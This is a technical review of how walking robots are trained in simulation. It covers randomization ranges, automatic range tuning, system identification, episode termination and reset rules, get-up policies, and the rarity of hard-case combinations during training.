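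$$\Delta m \in [\,p_{\min} - e,\; p_{\max} + e\,] = [-0.5,\; 2.9]\ \text{kg}$$

If the developer leaves the model uncorrected, both ends of the range move up by 0.8 kg, to 0.3 and 3.7 kg. A developer who copies a published range instead might use the -3 to 3 kg in *CrossBFM*. With the corrected model, about 42% of the draws from that range would make the simulated robot lighter than the real one could ever be.

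The payload also moves the centre of mass. If it sits 20 cm above the centre of mass of a 12 kg torso, the combined centre of mass rises by

$$\frac{2.4 \times 0.20}{12 + 2.4} \approx 0.033\ \text{m}$$

A centre-of-mass range of ±5 cm would include this shift, but ±3 cm would not. Attaching the simulated payload where the real one sits would be more accurate still, because the heavier simulated robots would then also be the more top-heavy ones.

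This calculation covers only the loads that the developer thought to weigh. A person holding up a third of the robot's weight reduces the load on its feet by about 12 kg, but a developer who only weighed equipment would not set a lower limit of -12 kg.

### Tuning after hardware trials

Developers make the next changes after watching the robot. When *HuMBLE* first ran its final policy on a G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff, so the developers added rougher terrain to the training. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but a stiff ankle works well on a flat floor and badly on bumps, so training on rough ground probably favors a softer one. A trial can therefore reveal a problem without showing which range to change.

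Unlike the other methods, real-world trials can expose a robot to conditions that are not on the developer's list. In tests by Liao and colleagues, a gantry, the frame that holds a robot up, sometimes got in the robot's way. A policy that they had trained by imitation, using a diffusion model, stayed mostly still when this happened, and people could safely put the robot back in position. They add that policies from reinforcement learning often behave erratically in such situations. A developer who sees this can add it to the simulator as a new event. But trials only reveal conditions that somebody tries or runs into, and people have good reason to avoid the dangerous ones.

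### What wide ranges cost

Developers don't make every range very wide, mainly because wider ranges make the policy cautious. A policy that can't detect how slippery the floor is has to use the same way of walking on every floor in its training.

Slightly widening a range can change which gait a policy learns. In a made-up example, fast walking earns a reward of 1 when friction is above 0.4 and nothing below that, because the robot falls. Slow walking earns 0.7 on any floor. If training draws friction evenly from 0.3 to 1.2, one floor in nine is too slippery for fast walking, which earns 0.89 on average. If the range starts at 0, one floor in three is too slippery and the average drops to 0.67, less than slow walking earns, so the policy learns to walk slowly everywhere, including on dry concrete. Giving the policy a memory of recent steps can reduce this trade-off by letting it infer the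 friction.

Cha and colleagues measured the effect on their humanoid TOCABI. They trained policies with three sets of ranges, then tested the policies in a different simulator with normal settings at 0.8 m/s, the highest forward speed in training.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Link mass, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
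| Motor torque | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The wide ranges increased the error by 32% compared with the reference ranges. The narrow ones increased it by 71%, presumably because the policy also had to cope with a change of simulator. Sideways walking and turning hardly changed. The exact errors should be treated with some caution, because in another test with normal settings and the same commanded speed, the policy with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 m/s, which implies a much larger error. The comparison still supports a middle setting for this robot and suggests that narrowing the ranges too far is risky.

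Slower learning is the other drawback, and the clearest measurement comes from a robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that a simulated hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn a block without randomization, and about 100 years to do about as well with it. The slowdown may be smaller for walking. ProtoMotions' guide says that randomization doesn't make training much harder in its developers' experience, and it recommends more sensor noise when in doubt.

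Many developers reduce this drawback by widening the ranges gradually. *HuMBLE* introduced rough terrain only halfway through training so that the robot could first learn the style of the recorded movements on flat ground.

### The objection that randomization may be unnecessary

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues trained policies for the four-legged Laikago without randomizing the robot's physics or adapting the policies on the real robot. Earlier researchers had used both to get policies to work on the Laikago. The new policies still walked on the real machine, with several gaits and at several speeds. Tests in altered simulators suggested that other design decisions were important for robustness. Xie and colleagues concluded that randomizing the robot's physics is neither always necessary nor enough by itself.

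The second half of that conclusion has held up well. Tan and colleagues had already needed a better motor model before randomization helped Minitaur, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz needed an actuator network years later.

The first half depends on the robot and on how well the developer knows it. In *Towards Bridging the Gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted the simulator carefully to each robot, then transferred policies to three main robots and ten others without randomizing the robots' dynamic parameters, which supports Xie's side. Liao and colleagues take a middle position. They varied only friction, the joints' zero positions and the torso's centre of mass, along with random perturbations, and they attribute part of their success on hardware to accurate modeling combined with "targeted randomization".

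In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing most of the ranges with random forces at the joints. Cha and colleagues compared an extended version of this method with ordinary randomization, with mixed results. In one simulated test, 82% of robots trained with random forces succeeded, compared with 94% of those trained with ordinary randomization. In a real-world test on a soft gym mat, the robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomization but got across with some of those trained with random forces.

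Xie's objection is about errors in the model of the robot. With a perfect model, a developer would still have to decide which floors, pushes and people to include in training.

### Letting an algorithm widen the ranges

The simplest algorithms widen the ranges gradually and automatically, but people still choose the final ranges. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplies all ranges by one number between 0 and 1. The number increases by 0.01 when the robot finishes an episode without falling and stays, on average, within 0.4 m/s of its commanded velocity. Otherwise, it decreases by 0.01.

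OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), also decides where the ranges end. Each quantity starts at a single value, so its range has no width. In some episodes, the program sets one quantity exactly to the edge of its range and draws the others as usual. It stores the policy's score for that edge. Once it has enough scores, it takes their average. If the average is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves inward. The program then clears the scores and continues. The policy therefore always trains near the limit of what it can handle. OpenAI tracked the total amount of variation as

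$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\,(h_i - l_i)$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities and $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the two edges of range $i$.

According to He and Xu, this method extended earlier work on turning objects in a robot hand to a physical Rubik's Cube. The robot solved the hardest scrambles in about 20% of attempts and easier ones in about 60%. OpenAI then tied two of the fingers together, put a rubber glove on the hand and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. None of this had occurred in training, but the hand still completed most of its moves, though less well than usual.

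This is encouraging evidence that training over very wide ranges can carry over to unfamiliar interference, even a kind of restraint. However, the algorithm only widened ranges for quantities that people had listed, and tied fingers were not among them. The network also had a memory, and the hand was bolted to a frame, so it could not fall over as a legged robot can.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), by Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, turns the idea into an optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

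$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P(\text{success}\mid\theta,\xi)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\Vert\,p_{\phi_k})\ \le\ \epsilon$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the distribution of conditions $\xi$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The first constraint requires the policy, with weights $\theta$, to succeed in at least a share $\alpha$ of episodes. The second limits the difference between the new distribution and the current one, $p_{\phi_k}$, as measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to at most $\epsilon$.

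In each round, the program trains the policy under the current distribution and records which episodes succeed. It can estimate the success rate under a new distribution without running new episodes by giving more weight to the recorded episodes that would be more common under that distribution. It then moves to the widest distribution that meets both constraints. If the policy succeeds too rarely, the program looks for a nearby distribution with a higher success rate before it widens again. Tiboni and colleagues tested this method on simulated tasks and on a real arm pushing a box whose physical properties were unknown, but not on a real walking robot.

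Neither algorithm can add the force of someone holding the robot's arm, because both only adjust quantities that a person has listed. Adversarial search, which looks for settings that make a policy fail, usually works from such a list too. Adding this force to the list might not be enough. A robot can't walk at its commanded speed while someone holds its arm, so an algorithm that counts this as failure would keep the force small. The developer would also have to define success for a robot that is being held, perhaps as avoiding sudden movements and not pulling.

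### Asking a language model

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write the reward and choose the ranges. GPT-4 first wrote candidate reward functions, with instructions to favour safe behaviour, and the program trained policies with them and kept the best policy. The program then tested that policy in simulation, changing one quantity at a time, such as friction, and recorded the lowest and highest values at which the policy still worked. GPT-4 used these limits to propose several complete sets of ranges. The researchers trained a policy with each set and compared the policies on the real robot.

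The best policy walked 34% faster on a four-legged Go1 robot than one trained with a human-designed reward and ranges, and it went 20% farther across several kinds of ground. The method also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, although the simulator could not accurately reproduce the ball's bouncy surface. Since GPT-4 wrote both the reward and the ranges, these results don't show how much the ranges contributed.

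A language model is trained on text that includes descriptions of people carrying robots, so it could plausibly suggest a condition that a developer forgot, such as being carried. DrEureka did not use this ability, because it gave the model a fixed list of quantities to fill in. A developer could instead ask the model to suggest missing events and write the simulator code for them. This would be an advantage over the other algorithms, but someone would still have to check that the simulated grip behaves like a person's.

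### Fitting the simulator to recordings

System identification means adjusting the simulator until it reproduces recordings of the real robot. An accurate simulator lets the developer keep the ranges narrow. SimOpt, an early version that He and Xu describe, adjusts the distribution of simulated conditions until simulated movements match real ones. BayRn, another early version, chooses the distribution by how well the resulting policies perform on the real robot.

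Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter call their method PACE, but it is unrelated to the 2026 Lite3 paper of the same name. They move the real robot's legs through set motions in the air and record the joints. An evolutionary search then tries many combinations of joint friction, damping, motor inertia, joint offsets and delay, and keeps those that best reproduce the recording. The simulated robot is also off the ground for this comparison, but the developer uses that simulation only to fit the joints. The policy then learns to walk on the ground.

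SPI-Active, which Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) present in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration*, also selects which motions to record. It first runs many simulations in parallel to find physical parameters that predict the recorded movements. It then chooses commands that make the real robot's motion as sensitive as possible to small changes in those parameters, so that the next recording reveals more about them. Policies trained in the improved simulator beat the alternatives by 42% to 63% on several walking tasks. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) replaces the hand-written physics with a learned model. The method adapts this model to recordings from a new condition and retrains the policy inside it, so developers don't have to widen the ranges to cover that condition.

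A learned model could in principle account for a new kind of event, but only if the event is in the recordings. Fitting a fixed set of parameters is riskier when the recordings include an event that those parameters don't describe. If somebody steadied the robot by its arm during the recording, the search could match the extra force only by adjusting the parameters it has, perhaps by raising joint friction or making the torso lighter. The simulator would then match the recording but use incorrect values for the robot.

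### Random forces without a named cause

Cha and colleagues' method goes furthest toward dropping the list. At the start of each episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights, which it never trains. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs extra joint torques of up to 50 newton metres and an extra force on the body of up to 80 newtons. Only half of the simulated robots experience these disturbances, because the policy needs undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait.

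Unlike an ordinary push, these forces change with what the robot does, as a person's grip would. Cha and colleagues tested the policies with a spring at every joint that pulled it back to its starting position. None of the policies had been trained with these springs. At a commanded 0.8 m/s, policies trained with ordinary randomization collapsed or stood still, while those trained with random networks still walked at 0.36 m/s. The springs were meant to imitate flexible joints, but they also resemble a mild restraint, so the result suggests that a policy can learn to tolerate some resistance that its developers did not specify in advance.

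It is less likely to help a robot on a hoist. A force of 80 newtons is only 8% of the 100 kg TOCABI's weight. Cha and colleagues also designed the random networks assuming that simulation and reality differ least when the robot is motionless and touching nothing.

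## How episodes start and end, and which states that removes

Random forces, like all randomization, can only train a policy on states the simulated robot reaches. The reset distribution and the termination conditions largely determine those states, and together they keep most walking policies from learning about anything that happens after a fall. Policies also lack experience of being lifted, but that gap has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

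### The rules that end an episode

Many programs end an episode when the torso touches the ground. Rofunc, a robot-learning code package, includes NVIDIA's code for training the four-legged ANYmal. That code ends the episode once the contact force on the torso exceeds 1 (presumably in newtons, so about the weight of a small apple). Knee contact also ends it, unless the developer switches that rule off. Rudin and colleagues only subtract points for knee contact instead.

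Tilt is another common criterion for ending an episode. The program measures it from the direction of gravity relative to the robot's torso. The vertical component of that direction is $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the tilt, so it is -1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it lies on its side. The documentation page *legged_robot_config.py* for LeggedGym-Ex, another training framework, gives a default limit of -0.1, or a tilt of 84 degrees. The program restarts the robot 0.1 seconds after it fails. LeggedGym-Ex also has a list of body parts that end the episode if they touch something, but the list is empty until the developer fills it in.

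Zhuang and Zhao (2025), in *Embrace Collisions*, describe the usual rules for ending a humanoid's episode as limits on tilt and on how low the torso may drop. In motion tracking, where a policy learns to reproduce a recorded movement, the program can compare the robot with the recording instead. Zhuang and Zhao end an episode when the torso is more than 0.5 metres from its target position, or when the joint angles are more than 1.0 radian (57 degrees) off. They also limit the error in the torso's orientation, but the limit is 1.0 radian in the paper's text and about 106 degrees in its equation.

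Episodes also end at a time limit, which is 20 seconds by default in LeggedGym-Ex, as it was for Rudin and colleagues. After a fall, the program counts all future reward as zero. After a time-out this would be misleading, because the robot could have kept walking, so Rudin and colleagues add the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. For a robot that earns $r$ per step on average, with their discount factor of 0.99, that estimate should be about

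$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^{k}\, r = \frac{r}{1-0.99} = 100\,r$$

A fall therefore costs as much as 100 steps' worth of reward, or two seconds of walking.

### Where episodes begin

When the ANYmal code in Rofunc starts a new episode, it returns the torso to the same pose and varies only the joints, the position on the terrain and the walking command. It multiplies each joint's normal angle by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and gives each joint a speed of up to 0.1 radians per second in either direction. By default, LeggedGym-Ex starts every episode with the robot upright and motionless. The robot can then reach a steep tilt only by falling, and the episode ends soon afterwards.

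Motion tracking offers more choice of starting states, because an episode can start at any moment of the recording. *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper about simulated characters that imitate recorded human movements, picks that moment at random, so a character learning a backflip begins some episodes upside down in mid-air. If it always began standing, it would have to master the jump before it could practice the landing, but jumping lowers its reward until it can land.

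### Why developers end episodes early

Ending an episode after a fall saves computation, which is a frequent reason for doing it, according to Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman*, an article about DeepMimic. Most robots fall quickly at the start of training. If a robot falls one second into a 20-second episode and stays on the ground, 95% of its samples come from after the fall.

According to *DeepMimic*, much of the network's capacity would also go into modelling the "futile states" in these samples, in the same way that a classifier learns little about a category that is rare in its data.

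Early termination also stops a fallen character from earning reward for moving on the ground, for example by waving its limbs in time with the recording. But it discourages falling only if staying upright earns a positive reward. If the average step reward were negative, the policy could improve its score by falling at once. The ANYmal code avoids this by raising any negative step reward to zero before adding the separate termination reward or penalty. LeggedGym-Ex also keeps rewards positive by default.

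*DeepMimic* measured the effect of leaving out each method. The scores below are average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, from tests in which every episode began from a fixed state and continued even if the character fell.

| Movement | Random starts and early termination | Early termination only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
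| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, the scores for the three acrobatic movements fell by more than half. The scores understate how much random starts matter, because without them a small backward hop scored 0.730 as a backflip.

Walking hardly changed, and most of these scores come from a single training run. For walking, the experiment supports early termination as a way to save time, but it does not show that the finished policy is better. The main drawback of keeping fallen states in training may therefore be extra computation. Early termination might matter more for a robot that learns from a reward for speed, with no recording to guide it.

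### One fall, step by step

Suppose a humanoid trains with LeggedGym-Ex's default settings, which include a push of up to 1 metre per second every 15 seconds. Its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground. At 15.00 seconds, a maximum push tips it forward, and it does not regain its balance. The times below are calculated as if the robot were a rigid pendulum pivoting at its feet.

At 15.30 seconds, the robot is leaning by 30 degrees. The policy has had 15 chances to respond, and training uses all 15 results. At 15.56 seconds, the tilt passes 84 degrees, which starts a 0.1-second delay before the restart. The torso hits the ground about 0.02 seconds later. At 15.66 seconds, the program ends the episode and puts the robot back on its feet. The robot is lying on the ground in about four of the episode's roughly 780 steps. Rofunc's torso-contact rule would reduce that to one at most.

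A real robot does not restart after a fall, so at 16 seconds it is lying on the floor, and its motors are still following the policy's targets unless someone or something has switched the policy off. By 26 seconds, the policy has sent another 500 sets of targets in response to readings that hardly ever occurred in training, so the network is extrapolating with weights trained for a robot on its feet.

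Extrapolation can work well when the new states resemble familiar ones. The characters in *DeepMimic* trained without pushes, yet the walking character withstood a push of 240 newtons from behind for 0.2 seconds, enough to speed up its 45 kg body by about 1.1 metres per second. The paper suggests that random variation in the character's actions during training prepared it. A robot lying on the floor is much further from anything it has practiced. The direction of its gravity reading has turned by about 90 degrees, its feet may carry no weight, and its arms or hips press against the ground.

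### Reducing rewards instead of ending the episode

Strict termination also prevents a policy from learning to recover, as Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, point out. Once the robot breaks a rule, nothing it does afterwards can affect its reward. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, breaking a rule usually removes only part of the later rewards, and the simulation does not have to restart. The share removed at each step is

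$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $c_i^{+}$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excesses, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the largest share that this limit can remove. "Clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its reward from that step on. If the violation continues for ten steps, the robot keeps 26%, so the policy gains by correcting the error quickly.

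On simulated flat ground, policies trained this way exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an earlier method, and earned more reward. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every limit strict, the policies earned no reward.

The method still uses strict limits for contact with the torso or knees and for hard footfalls, setting $p_i^{\max}$ to 1. A robot whose torso is on the ground therefore earns no reward at that step, whatever it does. Even if the simulation continues, the policy gets no credit for starting to get up. The policy can learn to recover from too much torque or tilt, but not from lying on the ground.

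### Why removing the rules would not add lifting

A developer can bring fallen states into training by removing the rules that exclude them, because simulated gravity already makes the robot fall. Removing rules doesn't add states in which the robot is lifted and held off the ground. Without a simulated hoist or hand, the robot always comes back to the floor, however long the episode lasts.

Termination rules only become a problem for lifting once the developer has added something that lifts the robot. If a solid simulated hand supported the torso with 114 newtons, like the helper in the earlier example, the episode would end as soon as the hand took any weight, because the ANYmal code checks the contact force on the torso regardless of what is touching it. Two people carrying a robot flat on its back would tilt it beyond LeggedGym-Ex's limit of 84 degrees. In motion tracking, lifting the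 robot more than half a metre above its target would break Zhuang and Zhao's distance rule. The developer has to change these rules too, or the new episodes will end before the policy can learn much from them.

LeggedGym-Ex has a setting, off by default, that fixes the torso in space. It could hold a robot off the ground, but the robot could not swing or come down. Starting some episodes with the robot hanging from a simulated rope would be more realistic.

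People often have to handle a robot after it falls. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots. Robots fell in 26 of 46 trials, and people had to help after 25 of those falls. Training on fallen states could teach a robot to get up by itself, which would reduce how often people lift it.

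### Training that starts on the ground

He et al. developed HumanUP, a method for teaching the Unitree G1 to get up. They prepared 20,000 starting poses with the robot on its back and 20,000 with it on its front, using half for training and half for testing. To make each pose, they randomized the joints, dropped the simulated robot from half a metre and let it settle for 10 seconds. The drop takes about 0.3 seconds, but it gives the policy no practice at being in the air because it happens during pose preparation.

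Training has two stages. In the first, a policy learns to get up by any motion, however violent, and the motion it finds takes less than a second. In the second, a new policy learns to follow that motion at an eighth of the speed, from many starting poses and on varied ground. A separate policy rolls the robot from its front onto its back.

In simulation, HumanUP got the robot up from its back in 95% of trials and from its front in 92%. When training used only one standard lying pose, these rates dropped to 65% and 30%, so the lying poses used in training have to vary. The 65% also roughly measures how well that policy extrapolates to starting poses it never trained on. On six real surfaces, from concrete to snow, HumanUP got the robot up from its back in 78% of trials, compared with 42% for the manufacturer's controller.

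*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren et al., 2025) starts episodes with the G1 humanoid on flat ground, supported by a platform, leaning on a wall or lying on a slope. In simulation, its method, HoST, succeeded in 94% of trials with the wall and nearly all trials with the other three setups. A real G1 stood up in all 20 trials, five with each setup. It also stood up in all three trials at each added load from 4 to 10 kg, and in two of three with 12 kg, twice the mass of its trunk.

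HoST is a partial exception to the rule that nothing in the simulator lifts the robot. Early in training, a force pulls the torso upward, an idea Huang and colleagues took from the way infants learn with support. The force acts only when the trunk is nearly vertical, and it weakens as the robot gets better at staying up. Without it, policies learned to stand up only from the platform. However, the force has a fixed direction and isn't attached to anything. To simulate a helper, a developer could start from this force, keep it until the end of training, and vary where and how it acts.

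Huang and colleagues also tested their policies in simulation under a steady forward or backward force and reported high success rates. Like a hold, this force is sustained, but it doesn't respond to what the robot does.

*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes FIRM, which starts episodes during a fall. The program picks a random moment from one of five recordings of people falling and getting up, puts the robot in that pose, and switches off its motors for 0.04 to 1.0 seconds. When the motors come back on, the policy has to limit the damage and get the robot back on its feet. Training follows only a few key poses from each recording and penalizes hard impacts.

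Xu and colleagues dropped three of the usual termination rules. They removed the limits on height and collisions because these would end the episode during every fall that the policy is supposed to learn from. They also removed the limit on distance from the recording because it would discourage the robot from moving between key poses in its own way. An episode ends early only when the joints or the torso move too fast.

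Xu and colleagues compared FIRM with HoST in simulation, running HoST from its published code. The table shows how often the robot stood up and stayed up.

| Test | HoST | FIRM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Uneven ground | 23.2% | 93.2% |
| Wavy ground | 10.2% | 55.9% |
| 10 kg extra load | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 12 kg extra load | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| 15 kg extra load | 35.6% | 60.2% |
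| 20 kg extra load | 5.0% | 21.2% |

The results on uneven ground probably reflect the training conditions as much as the methods, because FIRM was trained on uneven ground and none of HoST's four training settings was rough. The results with heavier loads are better evidence that FIRM handles unfamiliar conditions, since its training varied the load by only 1 kg in either direction.

Real-world results for HoST differ between laboratories. The robot stood up in every one of the developers' own trials, but in Xu and colleagues' trials on a flat mat, the G1 stood up with HoST in only 1 of 10, and they saw its legs cross as it got up. It stood up in all 10 trials with FIRM and all 10 with the manufacturer's controller. The mat or some detail of the set-up may explain why the HoST results differ, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on success rates from a single laboratory.

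In all three methods, the robot starts resting on something or falling towards it. None of them starts with the robot hanging from a hoist or lying in someone's arms. The payload tests don't cover these states either, because a load weighs the robot down instead of holding it up.

Training on fallen states might make a robot harder to carry. These policies rely on proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, rotation rate and tilt. When two people carry a robot on its back, its tilt is nearly the same as if it were lying on the floor, so a policy that gets up whenever it can might try to do so while they carry it. This is an inference, not a reported result. A developer could test it by supporting the simulated torso in the air and checking how the legs move.

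### Allowing contact anywhere on the body

Zhuang and Zhao wanted a humanoid to roll, sit and breakdance on the floor. They could not use limits on tilt or height, because their robot spends much of its time in positions that other programs count as failures. They kept only the limits on distance from the recording and checked them only when the robot was due to reach a target pose. Between those checks, the robot can take any posture and touch the ground with any part of its body. They also made the limits loose, because some of the recordings are physically impossible for the robot, including one in which the body floats above the ground until it stands up.

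Changing the rules was not enough, because the results also depended on which movements the policy was trained on. Zhuang and Zhao trained one policy on a selection that included many floor movements and another on AMASS, a large collection of recorded human movements in which people mostly stand. They then ran 1,000 simulated robots ten times each. The first policy completed 94% of attempts to get up from the ground, over 90% of other floor movements and all of the standing dances. The policy trained on AMASS also completed all the dances, but only 47% of the other floor movements and 1.5% of the attempts to get up. When given a crawling movement to follow, it went no lower than a squat.

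The policy trained on AMASS was allowed to touch the ground, but too little of its training required it to. A developer who removes a termination rule should therefore check how often the newly permitted states occur in training. The percentages, including the 1.5%, are somewhat generous, since an attempt counts as successful if it stays within the loose distance limits.

The first policy also worked on a real G1, with some differences from the simulation. In one breakdance move, the simulated robot got up using only its leg and knee, while the real one needed its hands for balance. The real robot's hands are rubber and bend, whereas the simulated ones are rigid.

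Even when any part of the body is allowed to make contact, the robot touches only the floor and itself. The floor can push on the body, but it can't pull on an arm or lift the robot, so a policy trained on rolling and sitting still hasn't been trained on being held.

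## Why rare conditions are seldom sampled and how to search for them

A robot never encounters a rope in training if the simulator has no ropes. Training can also miss combinations of conditions that the developer did include. If the friction range goes down to 0.3, some simulated robots will walk on slippery floors, but perhaps none will do so with a heavy load, a slow motor response and a badly timed push.

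### How seldom bad values coincide

Rudin and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots for a combined total of about 147 million steps. A full 20-second episode takes 1,000 steps, so the run had room for about 147,000 full episodes. Falls end some episodes early and start new ones, which raises the number of episodes but not the total simulated time.

Suppose the program draws friction from 0.3 to 1.2, added mass from -1 to 3 kg and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds, each evenly and independently, and draws again for every episode. The worst tenth of each range is friction below 0.39, added mass above 2.6 kg and delay above 18 milliseconds. All three occur together in one episode in a thousand. The table extends this calculation to other numbers of quantities and shows what happens if each robot keeps its first values for the whole run.

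| Quantities in their worst tenth | Expected episodes, with new values each episode | Expected robots, with values drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,700 | 410 |
| 2 | 1,470 | 41 |
| 3 | 147 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

The 147 episodes add up to 49 minutes of practice in 34 days of simulated time. If the combination involves six quantities, there is an 86% chance that it never comes up, and the developer would have to train about seven times as long to expect it once.

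Drawing each robot's values only once is common. Zeng and colleagues do this for friction and masses, as does *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots crossing obstacles. With 4,096 robots, about four would have all three bad values. At 12 minutes each, they would still get about 49 minutes of practice in total, but in only four different combinations instead of 147. Using more parallel robots helps. Zeng's largest runs, with about 524,000 robots, would include about 520 with three bad values, but would have only about an even chance of including one with six.

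Randomizing each condition independently can make a combination of bad conditions much rarer in training than in use, because bad conditions often have a common cause. Rain makes the floor slippery and can also blur a camera, and an old robot may have both weak motors and worn soles. *SafeFall* (2025), a paper on protecting humanoids when they fall, reports that real falls typically have several causes at once, such as a foot slipping during a control delay.

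### Why average reward gives rare failures little weight

Even when a rare condition comes up, it has little effect on training, because training weights each condition by its probability. Suppose a condition comes up in one episode in a thousand, and a good policy would earn about the same reward with it as without it. Earning nothing in that condition then reduces the policy's average reward by about 0.1%. A large penalty for falling would make the reduction bigger.

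Slippery floors can make a policy walk slowly everywhere if they are common enough in training, but not if they are rare. If a condition occurs in one of every 1,000 samples, a policy that earns 0 there because the robot falls, and 1 everywhere else, averages 0.999. Training therefore favours it over a more careful policy that earns 0.99 everywhere. If the robot's sensors reveal the condition, a policy could be careful only when necessary, but it has to learn this from roughly 98 of the 98,304 samples in each update.

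Policies can fail even on material they were trained on. *Athena-WBC* (2026) reports that SONIC, a published controller that makes a humanoid follow recorded movements, fails on a small share of its own training recordings. Rarity may not be the only reason, since the paper also notes that rewards for smooth, low-effort motion discourage the fast, forceful actions that some movements need.

### Why real failures seldom reach the simulator

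A real accident affects training in simulation only if somebody adds it to the simulator. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens, but many accidents are probably never added. If a robot thrashes while two people are carrying it, their first concern is to switch it off. The robot's log, if anyone saves it, contains joint angles, rotation rates and motor commands, but not where the people were holding the robot or how hard they pulled. A developer would need to know both to recreate the event.

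Falls are also hard to reproduce in simulation from recordings. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the humanoid Digit fell whenever its policy tried to walk backward. The method adjusts the simulator until its sensor readings match the real ones, but it found no settings that reproduced the backward fall. Adding recordings of falls didn't solve the problem. Small differences lead to very different falls, and the policy's actions become erratic because early termination leaves few such states in its training data.

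Leaving falls out of the recordings can also make a learned simulator fail to predict them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D as a neural network that predicts what the robot will do next. The network learned from 10,000 recorded rows, none of which was a fall. Its main versions predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in an ordinary physics simulator. Another cause was that only 13% of the walking commands used to train the policies were close to any command in the recordings.

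Some developers use failures on real robots to train or test their controllers. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the company's test fleet of four-legged Spot robots walks for over 2,000 hours a week, more than twice the simulated time in Rudin's whole training run. Engineers review the logs and recreate falls in simulation, but they can do this only for falls that the physics simulator can reproduce. A test fleet also reveals only the conditions it encounters. The conditions the company names are stairs, floor materials and weather.

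*SafeFall* identifies six causes of failure from experiments on a real robot. It then simulates 81,920 walks, each with one to three of these causes, and matches how often each combination occurred in the experiments. This avoids the unrealistic assumption of independence in the calculation above, but the simulations would still miss any cause that never came up in the experiments.

A single well-described failure can be more useful for training than a lot of general data. *Fail2Progress* (2025), which concerns robots that handle objects, uses an observed failure to generate 20 similar simulated situations for retraining. The retrained robot did much better than one trained on a larger set of untargeted data. A similar approach might work for a walking robot that failed while someone was holding it, provided the simulator could represent the hold.

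### Sampling hard cases more often

The simplest remedy is to change how often each condition appears in training. If the one-in-a-thousand condition made up a tenth of training, failing there would lower the average by 10% instead of 0.1%.

Zeng and colleagues do this for recorded movements. Every recording starts with a weight of 1, and recordings with higher weights come up more often. Every 200 rounds of training, the program tests the policy on all of them and updates each weight $w$:

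$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w / 0.999^{200} & \text{if the policy fails}\\ w \times 0.999^{200} & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

Each success multiplies a recording's weight by $0.999^{200}$, or about 0.82. The program keeps weights between 0.03 and 1, so a recording reaches the minimum after 18 successes in a row. A recording that the policy has never succeeded at is 33 times as likely to be sampled as one at the minimum. The minimum keeps easy movements in training so that the policy doesn't forget them.

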